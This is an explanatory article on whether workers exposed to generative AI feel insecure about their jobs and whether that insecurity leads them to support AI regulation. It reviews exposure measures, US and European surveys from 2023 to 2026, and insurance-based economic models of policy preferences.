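# Job insecurity and support for AI regulation among workers exposed to automation

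## What do job insecurity, exposure and AI regulation mean?

Job insecurity is a worker's sense that their job may end or change for the worse. Political scientists have long studied how it shapes what people want from government, mostly among workers who faced factory closures, foreign competition or industrial robots. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, has also reached desk work such as bookkeeping, translation and programming. Over the same period, governments have started to write laws on AI, and pollsters have started to ask the public about them. Whether workers who fear for their jobs also want AI regulated depends largely on how researchers define that fear, which workers they treat as at risk, and what respondents understand "regulated" to mean.

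### Job insecurity

In a classic 1984 article, Leonard Greenhalgh and Zehava Rosenblatt described job insecurity as a feeling of powerlessness to keep a threatened job. Later psychologists have mostly kept the emphasis on feeling. Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, define it as the perception that a job's future is unstable or at risk, however safe the job actually is. Economists often prefer observable signs, such as a temporary contract or an announced layoff. Perceived and observable insecurity can occur separately. *On the Reciprocal Relationship between Quantitative and Qualitative Job Insecurity and Outcomes* describes employees who feel insecure in a stable workplace, and others who feel safe despite a real threat to their jobs.

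Psychologists distinguish between cognitive and affective job insecurity. Cognitive job insecurity is the worker's judgement of how likely a loss is, and affective job insecurity is the concern or anxiety that accompanies that judgement. Two payroll clerks may both put their chance of losing the job at one in five, but the clerk with a paid-off house and a pension two years away will probably worry less than the clerk with neither. Görgens-Ekermans and colleagues measure the two separately, using the Job Security Index for the judgement and the Job Security Satisfaction scale for the emotional reaction.

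Surveys about AI differ in whether they measure how likely workers think they are to lose their job (cognitive job insecurity) or how much they worry about it (affective job insecurity), often without noting the distinction. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. This measure is cognitive, and it is narrow because it specifies both a cause and a deadline. Answers to a question about worry may differ. Some researchers do not separate the two. *A Person-Centered Approach to Job Insecurity*, for example, includes both the perceived threat of job loss and the worry about it in a single definition.

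Psychologists also distinguish quantitative job insecurity, the fear of losing a job, from qualitative job insecurity, the fear of losing valued features of it, such as pay growth, career prospects or interesting tasks. A payroll clerk might expect to stay employed but to spend the day checking a machine's output, with little prospect of promotion. This grievance might well shape what the clerk wants from government, but it falls outside the narrower sense of perceived job insecurity that matters for most of the evidence on AI. In that sense, perceived job insecurity is a worker's own estimate of, or worry about, the chance of losing the job.

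### How researchers measure exposure

Occupational exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up. It is a property of the work, regardless of what workers believe. It is also not a forecast of displacement, which happens only when a machine or AI system takes over work and someone loses a job as a result. Whether exposure leads to displacement depends on the employer's decision to buy the technology, its cost, the law and the demand for what the occupation produces.

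Payroll clerks are a good example for explaining the main measures. They compile and record employees' time and payroll data, according to *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET OnLine. They may also compute hours and commissions, post wages and deductions, or prepare paychecks.

Routine task intensity is the oldest of the common measures. A conventional computer program carries out steps that somebody has written down in advance, so economists expected repetitive, rule-bound work to be the easiest to automate. Autor and Thompson give the example of accounting clerks, close relatives of payroll clerks, many of whose core activities were codifiable procedures such as recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. In a version that David Autor and David Dorn published in 2013, each occupation has a rating for routine, manual and abstract work,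 and the index is

routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract),

where ln is the natural logarithm. "Manual" here means physical work that requires constant adjustment, such as driving through traffic, and "abstract" means problem-solving and management. Suppose a payroll clerk rates 8 for routine, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract work (the numbers are only an illustration). The index comes to ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 2, or about 1.4. A nurse with ratings of 3, 2 and 4 would come to about −1.0. The clerk looks vulnerable and the nurse does not.

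An index of this kind gives every payroll clerk in the country the same score. Task-based indices look at individual tasks, and some start from the individual worker. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, surveyed workers in Spain and used routine task intensity alongside a measure of how often each respondent did tasks that are hard to automate. On the second measure, a payroll clerk who enters hours all day is at higher risk than another who spends the afternoons settling pay disputes with managers.

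Other task-based indices still measure exposure by occupation but score every task in the occupation. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) built one for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, in *Generative AI and Jobs*. They asked 1,640 employed people in Poland to rate how far generative AI could automate tasks in their own broad occupational group, and experts reviewed a large sample of the ratings. The researchers then gave the corrected scores to an AI model as examples, and the model scored the remaining tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. An occupation's score is the unweighted average of its task scores, because the job descriptions do not record how much time each task takes.

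Payroll clerks' tasks have an average exposure score of 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The ILO's top exposure category requires an average of at least 0.6, and at least 0.5 after subtracting one standard deviation. The second requirement excludes occupations with a large block of hard-to-automate tasks. Payroll clerks qualify, since 0.61 minus 0.08 is 0.53. General receptionists have nearly the same average, 0.57, but their tasks vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Gmyrek and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit on the employment that the technology could affect if employers adopted it fully. A score of 0.61 does not mean that a payroll clerk has a 61% chance of unemployment.

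Studies of language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, often use a different set of scores. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had human raters and the model GPT-4 sort American work tasks into three classes. A task belongs in E1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, at the same quality. It belongs in E2 if the model alone could not do that but extra software built around the model could. The remaining tasks go into E0, no exposure. From the share of an occupation's tasks in each class, the researchers calculate a low, a middle and a high score:

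α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

A payroll clerk might have ten equally weighted tasks. Two fall into E1, such as answering an employee's email about a deduction. Six fall into E2, such as checking timesheets, because the model would need a connection to the company's records. The other two fall into E0. The clerk's α is then 0.2, β is 0.5 and ζ is 0.8. These values differ only in the assumption about surrounding software. By 2025, as Gmyrek and colleagues note, models had begun to carry out tasks with several steps and to operate other software. Because α leaves such software out, it is becoming a less useful guide to what employers can buy. Many later studies, including that of Hartley and colleagues, use β.

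The measures can disagree because they capture different things. Routine task intensity measures how repetitive the work is, while the ILO index measures how far generative AI could automate a task. Eloundou and colleagues score time saved, and deliberately leave open whether the saving helps the worker or replaces them. Payroll clerks do repetitive work with records and numbers, so routine task intensity and the ILO index both rank them high, but that ranking is open to dispute because ordinary payroll software has done much of the arithmetic for decades. An index based on old job descriptions still counts that arithmetic as the clerk's work, while a clerk describing this week's work may mention mostly exceptions and complaints. Eloundou and colleagues report that both their human raters and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty with tasks that existing technology could already automate reasonably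 well.

The gap is wide for other occupations. Assembly-line work is highly routine, yet a language model can do little of it. The reverse is true of writers. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) hand-labelled 70 occupations as computerisable or not and estimated probabilities for the full list. It gave writers and authors a 3.8% probability of computerisation, while Eloundou and colleagues' human raters gave them a β score of 82.5%. A probability is not the same quantity as a share of tasks, but researchers who picked "exposed workers" from one list would end up with very different people from those who used the other.

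### Five kinds of policy

A payroll clerk who expects software to take over their work could ask the government for several kinds of policy. Compensation, such as unemployment benefit, replaces lost income without restricting the technology. Finland tried another form of compensation in 2017 and 2018, when it paid 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month whether or not they found work. Retraining programs don't protect the old job either, but they pay for workers to learn the skills for a new one. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, for example, gives adult citizens credits to spend on approved courses.

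Adoption limits are meant to preserve jobs by slowing or restricting employers' use of labour-replacing technology. In 2023, for example, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained human operator aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Gallego and colleagues also include robot taxes and requirements that workers approve new technology in this group. They call such policies "protectionist", a term borrowed from debates about foreign trade.

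Workplace AI rules, by contrast, let employers use AI but govern how they use it on their staff. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who find jobs through apps such as ride-hailing services, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. A similar rule would give a payroll clerk some protection against dismissal by an algorithm, but none against a manager's decision that the payroll department is no longer needed.

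Safety regulation applies to the companies that develop powerful AI. It aims to prevent severe harm or a loss of human control through requirements such as testing, incident reporting, shutdown powers or a pause in development. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A model that complies with this law could still be used to automate payroll work, and a rule requiring a human driver in every truck would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

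Many polls do not let respondents make these distinctions. They ask whether the government should regulate AI, or something even vaguer. In 2017 the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked whether robots and AI are "technologies that require careful management". A respondent who agrees may be thinking of layoffs, privacy, faked videos or weapons. Agreement is evidence of a general wish for control, but it cannot count as support for safety regulation or job protection unless the survey also asks about particular policies.

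### From exposure to a policy preference

The hypothesis is that exposure makes workers feel insecure, and that insecurity leads them to prefer certain policies. Gallego and colleagues set out a version of this argument for automation in general and identify where it could fail. Workers may not know how exposed they are. Exposure might also affect their politics in another way, for example if people notice that employers value their skills less than before but don't connect the change to technology. Researchers therefore have to measure fear of job loss as well, because a link between exposure and a policy preference is not enough to show that exposure works through that fear.

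Researchers also have to establish whose jobs people are worried about. Political scientists call worry about one's own job or income a pocketbook concern, and worry about other workers or the country as a whole a sociotropic concern. A dentist who feels secure may still want strict AI rules because they expect AI to put many office workers out of a job. If most support for AI regulation came from sociotropic concern, secure and insecure workers might hold similar views. A survey question about "jobs in this country" can't show whether people want regulation to protect their own jobs.

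Most of the evidence is correlational. Researchers ask people about their job insecurity and their policy views, and check whether the answers are related. This can show that insecure workers hold different views, but not that insecurity caused them. Causation is even harder to establish for exposure to language models, which Eloundou and colleagues find tends to be higher in better-paid occupations. Comparing exposed and unexposed workers therefore partly means comparing richer and poorer ones, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the survey recorded.

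In a priming experiment, researchers prompt a randomly chosen group of respondents to think about a subject before they answer the policy questions. Because the group is random, any difference in the answers comes from the prompt. Gallego and colleagues primed some workers to think about technological change at work and compared them with an unprimed group and with people primed on other labour concerns. The second comparison helps to separate a reaction to technology from a reaction to job worries in general. However, a few sentences in a questionnaire are a poor substitute for months of expecting a layoff, and a prompt may change little if respondents already have the subject on their minds.

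A conjoint experiment is better suited to measuring trade-offs. Respondents choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. One package might combine a robot tax with mandatory testing of new models and a small rise in prices, while another offers retraining and no testing. Over many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a package's appeal, even among respondents who like all the policies. But because the experiment randomizes the packages and not workers' job insecurity, any difference between the choices of insecure and secure workers is again a correlation.

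## Do the workers most exposed to AI feel the most insecure?

On average, workers who are more exposed to AI are somewhat more worried about their jobs than other workers, but this gap seems to have opened only recently, and two people with the same exposure can have very different fears. The argument that exposure leads to support for regulation depends first on whether exposed workers are worried, because those who feel safe have no financial reason to want employers' use of AI restricted.

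### Which jobs are exposed

Most of the highly exposed jobs are in offices and the professions. Kochhar (2023), in *Workers’ views on the risk of AI to their jobs*, estimated that 52% of American workers in professional, scientific and technical services had high exposure to AI, more than double the rate for all workers. The share was 37% in finance, insurance and real estate and 36% in public administration. By contrast, 48% of workers in repair, personal and household services had little exposure, as did 43% in accommodation and food services and 45% in "managerial and administrative services". Despite its name, that last category includes a lot of cleaning, security and waste collection in American statistics.

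Many of the most exposed occupations, such as analysts and engineers, will probably still grow, according to the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025). Sector figures also average over very different jobs. A payroll clerk at a hotel chain works in a low-exposure sector but has one of the country's more exposed occupations.

Workers who are more exposed to AI mostly use it more. Hartley and colleagues found high use of generative AI in architecture, engineering, business and finance, which are all highly exposed, and low use in manual and personal-service work. But managers used it more than their exposure would predict, and office and administrative staff used it less. Government workers also used it little, even though Kochhar puts public administration among the most exposed sectors. A payroll clerk could therefore have a very high exposure score but rarely use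 AI.

### How likely workers think job loss is

Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves, from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among workers who used the technology in their jobs and 18% among those who did not. Few workers gave answers near these averages. Among non-users, 53% answered below 5%, so the rest must have averaged roughly 35% for the group's mean to reach 18%. Among users, 40% answered below 5%, and 10% thought they were more likely than not to lose their job.

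Far fewer than 25,146 people answered the job-loss question. The researchers left it out of the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used generative AI at work. In March 2026 they began asking non-users too, but only those who had heard of generative AI. The figure for non-users therefore comes from a single quarter, and nobody can tell from these data whether workers as a whole became more afraid of losing their jobs over time.

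The 20% average is also hard to reconcile with workers' expectations about job loss in general. Hartley and colleagues compare it with a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which American workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13%. Over two years that would come to about 24%, so the 20% average would make AI the expected cause of most job losses. Some respondents probably used the percentage scale to express worry rather than to make a forecast. The differences between groups are more trustworthy than the average itself, because a tendency to overstate the risk would presumably affect every group.

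Workers in occupations with higher exposure, measured by the β score of Eloundou and colleagues, put their risk at 21% on average, compared with 16% for workers in less exposed occupations. This gap is in the expected direction but small, given that individual answers range from zero to near certainty. Answers also differed widely among occupations that consist mainly of computer work. Among workers who used generative AI at work, software and web developers put their risk at 26.4%, while lawyers and judicial clerks put theirs at 10.9%. Lawyers might feel safer because the law reserves much of their work for licensed people, though Hartley and colleagues did not test that explanation.

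Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found a similar link in four waves of Gallup's American workforce panel, from 2023 to early 2026. Workers who scored higher on Eloundou and colleagues' exposure measure were more likely to expect technology to eliminate their job within five years, and the gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. By then, about 19% of all workers thought losing their job this way was at least somewhat likely. In most waves, only 3% to 4% thought it very likely.

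The gap looks wider in a four-country survey that asked about a longer period. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) asked workers in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026 how likely AI was to replace their job within ten years. Among white-collar workers, 40.4% thought it at least somewhat likely, against 28.8% of manual and service workers. Part of that difference may come from the Indian respondents, who were unusually worried about automation. Because the survey ran online, 84% of them had white-collar jobs, compared with 65% to 71% in the other three countries, so pooling the countries adds many worried people to the white-collar group. That group is also broad, combining clerks and sales staff with professionals and managers.

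### How the pattern changed after 2023

In 2023, workers in exposed industries were less worried about AI than workers overall. Kochhar reports that 32% of workers in information and technology expected AI to help them more than hurt them over the next 20 years, and 11% expected more hurt than help. Among all workers, 19% expected more help and 17% expected more hurt. In hospitality, services and the arts, where exposure is mostly lower, 14% expected more help than hurt and 40% were unsure.

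The 2023 and 2026 results differ partly because the questions did. The 2023 respondents said only whether they expected AI to do more good or harm overall, but an accountant can expect AI to raise her pay and still think she might lose her job to it. These two sets of answers alone don't show that exposed workers changed their minds.

Gallup's polls are easier to compare because they track one worry, that technology will make the respondent's own job obsolete. The share of American workers with this worry was 13% in 2017, 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports 27% for 2026, seven points more than a year earlier, which puts the 2025 share at about 20%, slightly below 2023. The question covers all technology, so some of these workers may have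 had robots or ordinary software in mind.

In the 2023 poll, workers with a college degree worried slightly less than those without one. By August 2026 they worried slightly more, by 29% to 25%, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the poll. Graduates tend to hold the exposed jobs, so the reversal fits a growing link between exposure and fear, but it is weak evidence on its own. Gallup (2026) put some questions in the same survey to a half sample of 600 adults, so the full sample was probably around 1,200, and not all of them had jobs. With at most a few hundred workers in each group, a four-point difference could easily arise by chance. Makridis used exposure scores directly, so the widening gap found in early 2026 is better evidence of the growing link.

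### Have exposed workers lost their jobs?

Exposed workers might be worried simply because people around them are losing their jobs. Hartley and colleagues looked for such losses by comparing occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In simplified form, their model is

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + b × exposure × after,

where "after" is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before. The occupation effect removes lasting differences between, say, payroll work and nursing, and the month effect removes swings that hit every occupation at once. The coefficient b then measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations. It captures the effect of AI only if exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel. A slump in technology hiring for some other reason would look the same in the data. As Equitable Growth's *Estimating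 AI exposure is useful for research* points out, most studies of exposure and employment cannot separate AI from other influences on the economy.

Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on job postings or on moves from work into unemployment. A ten-point increase in an occupation's predicted use of generative AI corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 on the β score. For each such increase, postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, but the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of about 8%. The share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, also within the margin of error.

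The researchers conclude that the data rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. That seems too strong for the unemployment result. Their margin of error allows for an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month. That share is typically about 1.1%, so it could have risen by a third without the study detecting it.

The workers' estimates also cover a later period than the data. Workers who answered in March 2026 were estimating their risk up to March 2028, but the postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025. Workers could be right about 2027 even if little had happened by 2025. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether workers are forecasting correctly or misreading their own experience with AI.

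In one version of their analysis, which used an exposure score from the AI company Anthropic, job postings did fall, by 11% for each ten-point increase in predicted use. They are reluctant to trust this result because the score is based largely on how people actually use AI. Firms that already need to cut labour costs may push their staff to use AI more, so weak demand for workers could be driving AI use rather than the reverse.

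Such averages may also miss some people's losses. Hartley and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that found negative employment effects among young and entry-level workers. The two sets of findings are compatible because an employer who stops recruiting junior accountants lays nobody off. The rate of job loss among employed people stays the same, while graduates struggle to find a first job.

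Many American employers were cutting staff by early 2026, though it is unclear how often AI was the reason. HR Dive, a trade publication on personnel management, reports that 21% of workers told Gallup in the first quarter that their company was reducing its workforce. Many of those who had lost their jobs blamed restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, but AI could have been a factor in any of these. Frequent AI users worry more about displacement, yet Gallup found that technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more.

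*Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,062 American adults from late September and early October 2026. More people than before were very concerned that those who want work can't find it. Brown and Rothschild write that AI "may not be taking Americans' jobs yet" but may already be shaking confidence. The question was about job seekers in general, so it measures sociotropic concern, not respondents' insecurity about their own jobs.

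### What else predicts insecurity

Among Americans who use generative AI at work, heavier users see a higher risk of job loss. Each extra ten hours of use a week went with an estimate 3.2 points higher, after Hartley and colleagues adjusted for broad occupation and demographics. The median user spends five hours a week on it, so hours of use alone would account for less than two points of that user's estimate.

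The kind of task may matter more. Among users with above-median fear, 33.9% used AI for writing, compared with 48.5% of less fearful users. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming and technology design. Hartley and colleagues infer that people feel replaceable once they have watched AI do the core of their job. It is also possible that workers who already feel threatened spend more time with AI to keep up.

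European data show the opposite relationship between AI use and fear. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries in spring 2025. In Britain, 48% of people who did not use generative AI saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of users. The answer options may explain part of the difference from the American results. Respondents could call AI an opportunity, a threat or both, so a user who felt both excited and replaceable would have chosen "both" rather than "threat". People who see an opportunity in AI are presumably quicker to start using it, too. The American workers were asked about losing their own job, which is closer to perceived job insecurity.

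Among American workers, worry about technology varies with age at least as clearly as with exposure. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, as Astro Awani reports, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 worried that technology would affect their job, compared with one in five aged 45 and over. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample. It fits the evidence of early losses among young workers, although the younger group includes many people in mid-career. By contrast, in the European survey a year earlier, people over 30 were more likely than younger people to see a threat.

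British findings on education and class are harder to reconcile. In April 2026, 45% of graduate workers worried that AI would replace their own job, compared with 34% of non-graduates, according to Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026), as exposure scores would predict. Yet in the Exeter survey, 58% of British respondents who called themselves working class saw AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. The surveys asked different questions, and some graduates consider themselves working class. Plausibly, people with few savings and poor alternatives feel threatened by AI even if it can do little of their work.

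In most of the eight European countries, women were also more likely than men to see a threat. In Britain, 41% of women did, compared with 34% of men. Heavier use of AI probably doesn't explain this difference, at least if the American pattern holds in Europe. In Hartley and colleagues' American sample, 27.8% of women used generative AI at work, compared with 38.0% of men.

How employers treat workers also seems to matter. In Makridis's data, workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected, were six to seven percentage points less likely to expect displacement. The link between frequent AI use and fear of displacement was also weaker when workers felt well treated, including when Makridis followed the same workers over time. Following the same workers rules out fixed traits, such as a pessimistic temperament, as the explanation,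 but rumours of layoffs could still make a worker feel both less respected and less safe.

Worry about other people's jobs is much more evenly spread than worry about one's own. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the British study behind the graduate figures above, found that 69% of workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, the same share as in the general public, but 55% of workers were not worried about their own job. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, almost the same share as among people aged 30 to 64. Konduparty reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work, with similar levels across age, gender and education. Because the question included other members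 of the household, a bus driver married to a payroll clerk would have good reason to say yes.

### What worried workers want from government

Workers' own expectations seem to be a better guide to their politics than their exposure scores. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample in Great Britain about the risks and opportunities of AI in their own jobs. 24% of workers expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain. These expectations correlated with experts' exposure measures, but were also related to education, gender, age and employment sector.

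Expected winners and losers supported redistribution to a similar degree but differed on immigration and on investment in education and training. Existing occupational measures of exposure could not account for these patterns. Green and colleagues do not report what either group thinks of adoption limits or safety regulation.

Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit, with offers rising from 60% to 120% of their current salary in steps of ten percentage points. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept less. The income they required was two to four percentage points of salary lower for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. Someone who expects to lose their job anyway gives up less by quitting, but Jacobs notes that pessimism could also explain the result, since pessimistic people might both accept less and expect the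 worst.

One in five workers refused even 120%, and the share was similar among low, middle and high earners. If they mean it, no realistic basic income would make up for losing their job, and they would gain more from a policy that preserved it.

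## Why would an insecure worker favour or resist regulation?

A worker who fears losing their job may want the government to replace the lost income or to help them keep the job. Political economists have a detailed theory of the demand for income replacement, which predicts that insecure workers will want more compensation. Support for regulation is harder to predict because the same rule can protect one worker's job and endanger another's. Two equally insecure workers may therefore disagree about whether to support it.

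### The insurance argument

In Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's classic 1981 economic model of welfare politics, the tax rate a person prefers depends only on their income. A flat tax pays for an equal benefit to everyone, so low earners gain and high earners lose. Two payroll clerks on the same wage should therefore want the same tax rate, even if one of them expects to lose their job soon.

Moene and Wallerstein, in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution* (2001), added the risk of losing that income. Wage earners in their model can lose their earnings to layoff, injury or illness, and may later find work again. Taxes reduce what they can spend while working but fund benefits for when they are not. Even a completely selfish worker therefore has a reason to pay for unemployment benefits, because they may need them too.

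A worker's need for insurance depends on both how likely they are to lose their job and how long they would then be out of work. Suppose a clerk has a 1% chance each month of losing a job and, once out of work, a 9% chance each month of finding another. In the long run, the clerk will be out of work 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, of the time. If the chance of finding a job drops to 4% a month, that share doubles to 20%, even though the chance of losing a job has not changed.

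*An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences* (Iversen and Soskice, 2001) links this second danger to skills. General skills, such as clear writing, are useful to any employer, while specific skills are useful only in one firm, occupation or industry. A payroll clerk who has spent ten years learning the pay rules of a single hospital group may earn well there and much less anywhere else. Of two workers with the same expected income, the one who earns more of it from specific skills stands to lose more income if laid off, and so should want more social protection.

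They tested this with international surveys from 1996 and 1997 in 11 rich democracies. One of their measures of specific skills used the ILO's classification of occupations. Plant and machine operators made up 8% of the workforce but 18% of the detailed occupations, which suggests that each operator has a narrow set of skills. Another measure used workers' answers about how hard it would be to find an acceptable job. In every country, people with more specific skills supported more social spending. An increase of one standard deviation in skill specificity went with an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation in support. Higher income had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction.

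Iversen and Soskice's index combined support for spending on unemployment benefits, health care and pensions with support for aid to declining industries to protect jobs. Such aid is more like limits on AI adoption than like compensation. Their result shows that workers with more to lose want some kind of protection, but it can't show whether they would rather keep their jobs or have their lost income replaced.

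Rehm (2011), in *Social Policy by Popular Demand*, found that the risk of unemployment, in addition to income, was a key predictor of support for unemployment benefits. Cusack, Iversen and Rehm (2006), in *Risks at Work*, also examined risk and income as separate influences on the demand for redistribution.

Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012), in *Insecure Alliances*, argue that the welfare state has broader support when the insecure and the poor are different people. Exposure to language models tends to be higher in better-paid occupations, so AI could make many people insecure who are not poor. Unemployment benefits might then gain supporters who had never expected to claim them. The insurance argument explains support for this kind of compensation, but it gives these people no particular reason to want limits on AI adoption or safety regulation.

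### Why a worker might rather keep the job

Gallego and colleagues point out that job protection lets workers keep their identities and social surroundings as well as their income. Even a large benefit may therefore not make up for losing a job. A hospital payroll clerk, for example, may be the person everyone there asks about their pay, and a monthly transfer will not restore that role. Some of the workers who told Jacobs they would refuse a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary may have had such losses in mind.

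Compensation also requires taxes. In Moene and Wallerstein's model, taxes cost the economy more than they raise, for example because people work less. This waste grows as the tax rate rises, and wage earners want less insurance as a result. Adoption limits also have costs, such as higher prices or slower wage growth, but these don't appear as a deduction on a payslip. Iversen and Soskice's data have a similar imbalance, because respondents were warned that more spending on benefits, health care and pensions might require higher taxes, but were not explicitly warned about the cost of aid to declining industries.

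Workers may also doubt that the benefits will arrive. Gallego and colleagues cite Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig's argument about foreign trade that, as welfare states come under strain, preserving existing jobs can look more realistic than compensating the people who lose them. The same could apply to AI. A payroll clerk already has the job, while a basic income depends on a law that parliament has not yet passed and a later government could repeal.

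### A simple model

A short calculation shows when a worker would accept the cost of a rule to keep a job. Suppose a worker earns a wage w, would have an income of b if out of work, and has a chance p of losing the job. A rule lowers that chance to p − d. It also costs the worker a share k of income, through higher prices for example, whether or not they have work. The worker has logarithmic utility, which means that halving their income hurts equally whether they start from $100,000 or $20,000. Without the rule, expected utility is

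(1 − p) × ln(w) + p × ln(b)

and with the rule it is

(1 − p + d) × ln(w) + (p − d) × ln(b) + ln(1 − k).

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the worker gains if

d × ln(w/b) > −ln(1 − k).

The left side is the value of the added security, and the right side is the cost of the rule.

In an illustrative case, a payroll clerk earns $50,000 a year, would have $20,000 if out of work, and has a 0.20 chance of losing the job. An adoption limit would lower that chance to 0.15. If utility is logarithmic in income, the utility gain from the lower risk is 0.05 × ln(2.5), or about 0.046. The clerk would therefore accept the rule if it cost less than about 4.5% of income, or roughly $2,240 a year while employed. Before its cost, the rule raises the clerk's average income by only $1,500, which is 5% of the $30,000 gap between wage and benefits. The clerk would pay more than that because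 each dollar matters more when income is low.

Relative risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike an uncertain income, and logarithmic utility sets it at 1. Moene and Wallerstein report that empirical estimates are consistently above 1, so the model probably understates what security is worth. With a risk aversion of 2, the clerk would give up as much as 5.8% of income.

The starting risk p does not appear in the final condition, so a clerk whose risk fell from 0.50 to 0.45 would give up the same 4.5% of income as one whose risk fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Insecure workers therefore value a rule more than secure workers only if it lowers their risk by more percentage points. Many adoption limits plausibly would. If a rule cut everyone's risk by a quarter, the risk of a clerk who started at 0.20 would fall by 0.05, while that of a lawyer who started at 0.04 would fall by only 0.01. With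 the same ratio of wage to benefits, the lawyer would give up about 0.9% of income.

The value of compensation, by contrast, depends directly on the risk of needing it. Raising out-of-work income from $20,000 to $30,000 is worth 0.20 × ln(1.5) to the clerk, or about 7.8% of income. The same increase is worth only 2.0% to someone with a 0.05 chance of losing the job. On these numbers, the clerk would pay more for the higher benefit than for the adoption limit. The theory so far gives no general reason to expect insecure workers to prefer protection.

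Doubt that the government will pay the higher benefit, or an identity tied to work, can reverse that order. If the clerk thinks there is only an even chance that the government will pay, the benefit's value drops to about 4.0%, just below that of the adoption limit. If being out of work would also feel as bad as a further 20% cut in income, the adoption limit's value rises to about 5.5%, but the benefit's value does not change because the clerk would feel that extra loss with or without it.

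A safety regulation that requires AI developers to report serious incidents does not change the clerk's chance of losing the job, so d is 0 and the wish to keep the job gives the clerk no reason to support it. The clerk may still want the rule out of fear of a disaster, but a secure worker could have the same fear. A pause in AI development is also safety regulation, but it might delay the software that would replace the clerk. In that case d would be positive, and the clerk could support the pause without caring about safety.

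A rule can also raise a worker's risk. Suppose a limit on building data centres raises an electrician's chance of losing work from 0.05 to 0.10. If the electrician has the same wage and benefits as the clerk, they would give up about 4.5% of income to stop it, as much as the clerk would pay for the adoption limit. Under the model, insecure workers should therefore favour rules that protect their own jobs and resist rules that threaten them. They have no job-related reason to care about other rules, apart from the cost.

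### Climate policy as a threat to jobs

Climate policy threatens jobs in polluting industries, much as some AI regulation might threaten work that depends on AI investment. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, surveyed adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in 2012. They matched 4,009 working respondents to the greenhouse gas emissions of their industries and divided the industries at the midpoint in each country. The main measure was support for international cooperation to cut emissions "even if this involves significant costs", which was about seven percentage points lower among workers in the more polluting half. These workers also rated cutting emissions as less important for their country and were willing to spend less of their income on it.

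The gap is in the direction the model predicts, but Bechtel and colleagues measured where people worked and did not ask whether they feared losing their jobs. They expected climate policy to lower both wages and job security in these industries, and their result cannot separate the two effects.

In a conjoint experiment on climate treaties in the same surveys, sanctions on countries that missed their emission targets put off workers in high-emission industries significantly more than other workers. Sanctions make a treaty harder for a government to ignore, and therefore a more credible threat to a polluting employer.

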